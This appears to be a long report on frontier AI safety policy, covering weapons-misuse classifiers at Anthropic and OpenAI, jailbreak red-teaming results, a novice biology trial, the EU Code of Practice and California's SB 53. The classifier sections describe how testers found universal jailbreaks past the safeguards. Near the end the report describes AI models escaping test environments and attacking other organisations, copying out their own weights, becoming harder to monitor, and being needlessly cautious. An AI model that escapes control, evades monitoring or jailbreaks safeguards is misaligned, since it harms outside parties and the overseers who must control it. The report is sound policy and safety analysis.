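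This may help explain why the companies have not written their own frameworks. They already answer to a regulator before release, and they may see little benefit in announcing stricter rules than the state requires. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai (Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity". Zhipu has less excuse than the other two, because it signed a promise to publish a framework and nothing in the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe prevents it from doing so.

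Chinese developers may also do more testing than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. A Concordia survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. A company can still fix a model because of private tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frameworks rather than wait for companies to adopt them voluntarily. They argue that frameworks suit China's existing emergency system, which covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Thresholds and planned safeguards would fall under prevention, and tests for dangerous abilities under monitoring. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

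## Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

A safety framework protects people only once the company builds the safeguards it describes. One of those safeguards, the classifier, spread between companies along with the frameworks. A classifier is a separate model that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and blocks dangerous content. In January 2025, Anthropic published a method for building classifiers against weapons misuse, and by May it was using them on a new model. OpenAI launched a comparable system in July, and by the end of the year xAI was also using filters against biological and chemical weapons.

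### A second model to check the first

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users can often get past this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model ignore its restrictions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs reliable help with most of those steps.

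A classifier can help even if it lets some answers through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). This figure is only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and an attacker could fill some gaps from textbooks.

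Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did the research to meet the company's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Their system has two classifiers, both language models with extra training. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model generates it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off.

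To measure the classifiers' effect, the researchers reran a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The sample understates the value of refusal training because the attackers wrote these prompts to get past safeguards, and the model is much more likely to refuse a direct request for a weapon.

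### Training from written rules

The classifiers learn from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of plain-English rules for what to block and what to allow. Under the version for chemical weapons, they should block help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the rules for what to allow, a classifier might learn to block all of chemistry.

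The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs translated and rephrased these examples, or combined them with known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invented further attacks.
4. The researchers added ordinary, harmless requests and answers that they had collected from contractors.

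If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

Training the output classifier is harder because each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, while the classifier has to give a score after every token. The researchers penalised it at each token. If *p* is its estimated probability of harm, the penalty is −log *p* for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. For a harmful text, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate up to that point in the text. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high score ends the answer.

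### What the tests found

Anthropic's best-known results come from two different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

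The second system used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of the training data. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. With the same improvements, the prototype's broader CBRN rules led the system to refuse about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

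The low overhead was therefore measured on a system that no human had tried to break. Practical versions did less well once people attacked them. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then reported on a first-generation system set to refuse very little. Attackers made 695,000 attempts, this time with eight questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses, four of which got at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

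Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built a successor that evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

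A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences. If the researchers had penalised every position equally in training, the probe would have learned to give any such opening a middling score for harm. They instead averaged its scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the positions with the highest scores. The probe could then give the opening a low score and raise it when harmful content appeared.

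The successor uses 3.5% as much computing power as the first-generation system. If that system added close to the 23.7% computing overhead reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with the earlier 0.38% exaggerates the new design's improvement, because their own first-generation system refused only 0.073%.

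The evidence that the successor is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced between three and four serious weaknesses on average. Even if the new system were no stronger, attackers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

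### Most flags are false

A refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals per million harmless requests, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The prototype's 44% would have meant 440,000.

How likely a flagged request is to be harmful depends on what share of all requests are harmful, which outsiders don't know. Suppose one request in 10,000 seeks serious help with a weapon and the classifier catches 95% of those. In a million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and falsely flag hundreds or thousands. The table shows the same calculation for one harmful request in 100,000. The calculation uses the measured refusal rates as the rates for harmless requests, which is nearly accurate if almost all requests are harmless.

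| Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | False flags at 0.38% | Share of flags that are false | False flags at 0.05% | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 3,800 | 98% | 500 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3,800 | 99.8% | 500 | 98% |

A company can still reasonably block an answer on the basis of one flag, because a wrong refusal usually does the user little harm. Banning an account or calling the police needs much better evidence. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on traffic in general, so false flags affect students and scientists more than other users.

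### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers running. It was the company's first model under ASL-3, the set of safeguards it had outlined in 2023. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also thought it performed differently in kind from any model they had seen. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and the policy then in force required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show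 that the model was sufficiently far below it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same system card, stayed at ASL-2, according to Anthropic.

This rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic, where it belongs when the tests are poor and the possible harm is great. It also meant the company could strengthen its safeguards without ever finding out whether the danger was real. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it called this difficulty a "zone of ambiguity".

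At first the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the term "CBRN" also includes. Anthropic wanted to block long sequences of help that went beyond what people could already find without a language model. It was not trying to stop users from getting single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop jailbreaks that work only on a few questions.

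Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed and planned for them. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards, the bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and contractors search public forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak is found, the company generates variations on it and retrains the classifiers, which it expects to take days to weeks. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems. Because model weights are very large files, this limit would make them slower to steal and give the company more time to notice.

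In 2023 Anthropic promised to release an ASL-3 model only if expert attackers failed to get significant help from it. The 2025 standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that it met this standard, although its testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified fixes. The new wording is more realistic, since no classifier stops every attack. But an outsider could have checked the old promise against a red team's results, and it is much harder to judge how many successful attacks "robust" allows.

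### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI faced the same decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. In its system card, OpenAI gave nearly the same reason as Anthropic. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

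OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. Two other models check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first determines whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see it.

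OpenAI tested each layer separately, so readers can see what refusal training achieves without the classifiers.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Refusal training | High-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of its flags were correct |
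| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |

The system blocks dangerous text only if it sets off both the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor. If their detection rates of 96.0% and 83.8% held for the same material, the two together would catch about 80%. The refusal training missed 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, so about 2.4% would get past all three safeguards. That estimate is probably too low for a skilled attacker, because a disguise that gets past one layer may also get past the next. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, described the training and the reasoning monitor as "moderately robust" and warned that sophisticated users might do better than OpenAI's test prompts did.

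Before the release, 16 red-teamers with PhDs in relevant fields made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to information that ordinary users don't have, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours but thought the product was more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

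The last layer is finding and banning attackers' accounts. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. Automated systems and human reviewers look for such users and ban them, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police. When OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through this process, reviewers identified and banned every active red-teamer's account. An attacker who spreads questions across many accounts would be harder to spot, and OpenAI lists this tactic among the threats it prepared for.

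The two companies' systems are alike, but nothing in their publications shows that OpenAI copied Anthropic's. OpenAI said its work in this area went back more than a year. Ideas may have passed between them through shared outside experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, advised both companies, and the British institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI tested both companies' safeguards. By January 2026 Anthropic also had a two-stage system, and Cunningham and colleagues cited OpenAI's as related work. They noted that OpenAI's first stage screens for a topic, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get round the safeguards.

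NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, approved of OpenAI's caution, and its *Risky Business* calls the High rating a "significant step". Others were uneasy that so much depended on a company's choice. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer as saying that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

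### Google, xAI and Meta

Google made the same kind of precautionary decision with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, within about three months of Anthropic's.

xAI's framework of December 2025 drew the clearest line between classifiers and refusal training, with filters for biological and chemical weapons and the model's own refusals for cyberattacks. But its one-in-20 limit on answering restricted questions does not distinguish between the two methods. A model could meet it because it refuses reliably or because a filter catches what the model lets through. The difference matters for security, because a thief who steals the weights leaves the filter behind.

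Meta tested Muse Spark before and after applying its protections, which measures the combined effect of all of them. OpenAI tested its layers of protection separately, so outsiders can see which one is weak.

### Evidence on whether models help novices

These safeguards rest on the claim that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who acknowledged when the company released ChatGPT agent that some people think the risk is not real and that models only provide information a search would find.

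OpenAI had tested this with a quiz. People with a background in science or engineering, but not biology, answered questions about two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average score for one biological agent was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, the scores were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect, but the study was not designed to detect a small or moderate one. Participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the result is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do.

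Seven outside experts tried a version of the model without refusal training. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The researchers gave 76 of them access to the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,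 with the safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, so the trial directly addresses the question Anthropic could not answer in May.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These results show no sign of a benefit from the models, but nine successes in total are too few to be good evidence against one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

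There were some signs of modest help. On growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

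Participants had trouble getting reliable help from the models. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most design work, and people who used them more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to language models came to think less of them, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing something. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

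The trial has limits that cut both ways:

- **Too few successes.** The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.
- **An easier setting than real life.** Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project.
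- **Little practice with the models.** Everyone had four hours of training in using them. A determined person might learn to get much more out of them.
- **Old models.** The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board and could give input on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

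The result weakens the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into weapon makers. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3, because the company had said only that it could not rule out significant help, and the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold effect. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had put a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully", so even a much bigger trial might not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

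### Blocked research and open models

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or study disease. OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that they would block some safe uses. Its red-teamers reported 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious. Anthropic's newer system refuses far less overall, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

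Both companies respond by making exceptions. Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of the classifiers' blocks after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. In 2025, OpenAI was building a similar programme that would give vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use biology but still no help with weapons. Exemptions should work for a large laboratory or a drug company, but they are less useful to a student, or to a researcher at a small institute with no existing relationship with either company. Each exemption also gives people a reason to steal the exempted account.

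Open models are a more serious problem, because their users can run them without a classifier and train away the refusals. The safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the danger only while their models can give help that open models can't. As open models catch up, a would-be attacker has less reason to spend dozens of hours looking for a jailbreak. Delaying attackers may still be valuable if governments and laboratories use the time to strengthen other defences, such as controls on dangerous materials.

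## The European Union's Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet this requirement. Its Safety and Security chapter borrows heavily from the frameworks that companies had already written voluntarily.

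### What the AI Act requires

The Act has two sets of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risks as those that are specific to highly capable models, significantly affect the European market and can spread through the products and businesses that use the model.

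The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens (6 × 200 billion × 8.3 trillion ≈ 10²⁵).

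A fixed threshold covers more models every year. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider ones based on capabilities, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

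The Act does not specify which tests a company must run or how well it must protect its servers. Testing methods were changing too fast to write into a statute, and the technical standards that European law usually relies on for such details take years to agree on. A code could be ready sooner and would be easier to revise.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work in autumn 2024. Three groups wrote the safety chapter, chaired by Matthias Samwald (risk assessment), Yoshua Bengio (technical safeguards) and Marietje Schaake (governance). Bengio and vice-chair Markus Anderljung had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks", the 2023 paper on which much of Google DeepMind's approach is based. Some of the same people therefore influenced both the Code and the company frameworks, and a resemblance between them does not necessarily mean that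 the drafters copied from companies.

The groups released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each from companies, researchers and civil society. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mainly simplified the structure and clarified details.

Google and Meta complained publicly in February 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act. The disputed points included outside testing and copyright. Civil-society groups wanted the Code to cover more and objected when the third draft made it optional to assess risks such as large-scale discrimination.

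Both sides got part of what they wanted. Outside testing stayed in the final chapter, with exceptions. Companies must consider public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for systemic risks. But the only risks they must assess for every covered model are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### From company practice to the Code

The table compares the final chapter with what companies were already doing. The counts come from METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company frameworks.

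| Subject | Company practice | What signatories must do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Twelve companies had published one | Write one, review it at least yearly, record any failure to follow it, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy | Taken over, with a regulator added |
| Risk tiers | Nine frameworks had capability thresholds | Define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will reach a higher one | Tightened; the forecasts are largely new |
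| Acceptable risk | Nine frameworks had conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development | Justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and proceed only if it is | Tightened |
| Security | Eleven frameworks covered theft of model weights | Defend against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups | Tightened |
| Model reports | Companies published system cards at times of their choosing | Give the AI Office a detailed report by the time of release, and update it every six months for leading models | Tightened |
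| Outside evaluation | Mostly at the company's discretion | Use independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions | Tightened |
| Access after release | Bug bounties and selected testers | Give enough independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Mostly new |
| Serious incidents | No common deadlines | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days | New |

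The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Measure 4.1, the Code's rule on tiers, addresses a weakness in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which left ASL-4 undefined. A company whose model has reached the top tier must define another one above it. The tiers must also be measurable. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the vaguer cyber threshold that Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025, weeks after Google had signed the Code, or with xAI's undefined tiers of June 2026.

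The AI Office may have more exact versions of the frameworks than the public does. Signatories must send it their full frameworks, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

Measure 4.1 also partly addresses Simeon Campos's complaint that Anthropic had never stated how much risk it would accept. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each harm and explain why the result is acceptable. However, the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Each company also chooses its own limit, so two companies that find the same risk could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

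A company that finds the risk unacceptable must stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced that risk, and may have to withdraw a model already on sale. The chapter contains no emergency exception like Anthropic's and no competitor clause like OpenAI's. But signatories may consider the abilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, so a company could still argue that its model adds little to it.

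#### Security

The Code requires companies to plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that its third security level should stop. Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 at the time for models that could help with weapons, and Anthropic required comparable protection only for models that needed ASL-3.

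Signatories must keep a register of every copy of a model's weights, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of people who can access them. The code's definition of an insider includes AI models, so signatories must also isolate each model from surrounding systems to stop it from copying out its own weights. Signatories can phase in these protections as a model becomes more capable.

The Code's security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Under this exemption, each new open model can reduce the security the Code requires of other developers.

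#### Reports, evaluators and incidents

A model report must contain much more than a typical system card. The company has to explain its decision to proceed, list the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only its best results.

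The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one immediately and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The Code sets no such deadline for informing the public, so a delay like the one before Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card could happen again, although the AI Office would have at least the short report on the day of release.

The Code changed outside evaluation more, making it the default three months after OpenAI had made it optional. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

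After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model for further study. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must eventually explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed.

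### How much was already common practice

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the Code with companies' public documents. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they looked for matching passages in the frameworks, model cards and other documents of more than a dozen companies. They found relevant text from at least five companies for most measures.

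This shows that most of the draft had some precedent, but not that the companies had met its requirements. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether any company complied, and a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it is matched with. METR's counts suggest that some parts of the draft had more precedent than others. All twelve frameworks covered limits on deployment and some form of accountability, but only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

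The Code then began to influence the companies in turn. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published texts covering harmful manipulation after the Code came out. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, but OpenAI and xAI wrote theirs partly with European rules in mind. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

METR, which had proposed such policies in 2023, published a template for company frameworks in November 2025 that drew mainly on the Code's safety chapter (METR, 2025). METR said it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company can therefore follow much of the Code's outline and still fall short of what METR considers safe.

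### Did the industry write its own rules?

Some of the critics' evidence comes from the Commission itself. The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, recommending the Code to companies: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The Code's glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept among themselves as best. Signatories often have to go further and meet the "state of the art", but the companies do much of the research that determines it.

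Academics, safety experts, rightsholders and civil-society organisations took part in the consultation alongside companies, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC). Independent experts led the drafting, and they kept requirements that large companies had opposed.

The best defence of borrowing from companies' existing practice is that a regulator can fairly require only what somebody knows how to do. In 2025, nobody could reliably show that a highly capable model would not undermine its own safeguards, so a rule demanding such proof would have either effectively banned these models or encouraged companies to pretend they had it. Measures that companies already used were at least known to be feasible.

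That argument works for test methods, but it does not explain why companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. Deciding how much danger the public should bear is a political choice, and in other industries regulators make it. The drafters also did not follow the argument consistently. They required deadlines for reporting incidents and free access for researchers, which few companies had offered, because these needed no scientific breakthrough. The charge that industry wrote the rules is therefore exaggerated for the Code as a whole, but it is fair for the limit on acceptable risk, which is the Code's most important number and is set by each company.

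### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other full signatories are small European firms that build no models covered by the safety chapter.

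xAI signed only that chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. NVIDIA, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

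IBM and Mistral had not kept their promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework. By signing the Code, they accepted a similar duty for any model with systemic risk. They could still meet it largely out of public view, because the full framework goes to the AI Office.

Signing the Code does not change which duties a company has. Under *Article 55*, companies that do not sign must prove to the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means" of complying. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it presented this approach as more predictable and less paperwork (European Commission, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signatories are not automatically presumed to comply with the Act, because only formal European standards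 can provide that presumption.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine companies for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can now also demand information, test models itself and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

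The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

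In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined either company.

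Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model during testing. The Act exempts research before a model goes on sale, but Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reported that lawyers disagreed about how far this exemption extends. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market.

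On this reading, the duty begins only when the model escapes, so it cannot require precautions that would have prevented the escape. The Code does cover such precautions, because its signatories, including both companies, promise to assess and reduce risks throughout development. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so a court may have to decide how much of that promise the Act requires them to keep.

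The Commission also has to be able to check what companies tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and calls for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. When the new powers took effect a year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

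## California: from a vetoed bill to the first frontier AI law

In September 2025, California became the first American state to pass a law specifically about the safety of the most capable AI models. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had spent two years on the subject. The law demands far less than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

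### A bill for "responsible scaling"

Senator Scott Wiener's first proposal, SB 294, was public before any company had a framework. Time magazine reported on it on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic's policy took effect. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Wiener proposed that AI companies be "required to practice responsible scaling". They would tell the state which risks they tested for, how they planned to improve the tests, what they would do at the first signs of danger, and under what conditions it would be dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities.

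This is very close to what ARC Evals published two weeks later under the headings of evaluation, response and limits. The two are similar because Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. The Center's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the bill in the press release. The same small group took the idea to a company and a legislature at about the same time, so California was not simply copying Anthropic.

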